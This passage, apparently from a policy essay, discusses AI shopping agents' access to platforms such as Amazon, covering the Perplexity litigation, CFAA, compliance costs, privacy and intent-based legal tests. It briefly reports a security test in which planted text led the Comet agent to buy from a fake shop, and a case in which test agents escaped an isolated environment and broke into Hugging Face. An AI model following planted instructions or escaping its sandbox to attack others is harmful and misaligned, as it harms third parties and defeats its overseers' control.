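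Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon's advertising revenue in 2025 was about $68.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. If agents that ignore ads reduced that revenue by 5%, Amazon would lose about $3.4 billion a year.

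The security risk is real even if a platform also has a commercial motive for shutting agents out. Planted text can mislead a shopping agent, and Comet once bought from a fake shop in a security test. Looking at how a platform's rule works is more useful than looking at its motive. If safety is the reason, an agent should be able to get in by becoming safer, and the platform's own agent should meet the same standard.

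Amazon does poorly on this test. It doesn't let outside agents buy from its store, yet Wu notes that its own "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites. The large US banks do somewhat better because they let authorised services read data, though their ban on transfers also protects their cheap deposits.

Neutral rules can also favour large companies. If registration, audits and record-keeping cost an agent company $200,000 a year (an invented figure), that is 20 cents per user for a company with a million users and $200 per user for one with a thousand. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) expects the bill to let startups compete "on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". Self-certification and a right of appeal would help, but the FTC would need to keep the process cheap.

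The EFF, a civil-liberties group, says big companies too often use the CFAA to bully upstarts, and that even people who only build tools for others ask it about the legal risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the Perplexity ruling as a win for independent journalism and research.

Privacy concerns don't clearly favor either side. The Assistant sends Perplexity screenshots of pages from the user's account, and a list of past orders can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. A shopper may be happy with that, but someone who shares the account might not be.

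### Intent and identity

Wu argues that courts should ask for whom an agent is acting, regardless of where its browser runs. An agent that buys what its user asked for would inherit the user's permission to access the shop's site. It would lose that protection if its operator also used the visit for its own purposes, such as copying the shop's catalogue. This is a better rule than one based on the server's location, because the customer and the purchase are the same either way.

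A test based on the user's intent is much easier to apply in court than during a transaction. Wu concedes that the platform never sees the user's instruction, and suggests that the facts can come out when the two sides exchange evidence. But a restaurant has about a second to decide whether to accept a booking. It can see behaviour, such as a tenth reservation for the same evening, but has to guess the intent.

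Wu also argues that Perplexity's alleged disguise shouldn't count against it, because Amazon was objecting only to the user's choice of tool. That is reasonable as a limit on criminal law, but it would be harmful as a general rule for the web, because operators already have good reason to hide that their agents are agents. A modest civil fine would discourage disguise without treating operators as hackers.

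Knowing who runs an agent doesn't make the agent safe either. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by the evaluator METR that found about 700 agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI could have passed any identity check. Such a check would have told Hugging Face whom to call, which is very useful after an attack, but it wouldn't have prevented this one.

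A delegation that the site can check would help it link an agent's identity to the user's intent. If the delegation is for "one table, this Friday, deposit of no more than £40", the restaurant knows what the user wants and can refuse a second table or a £400 payment.
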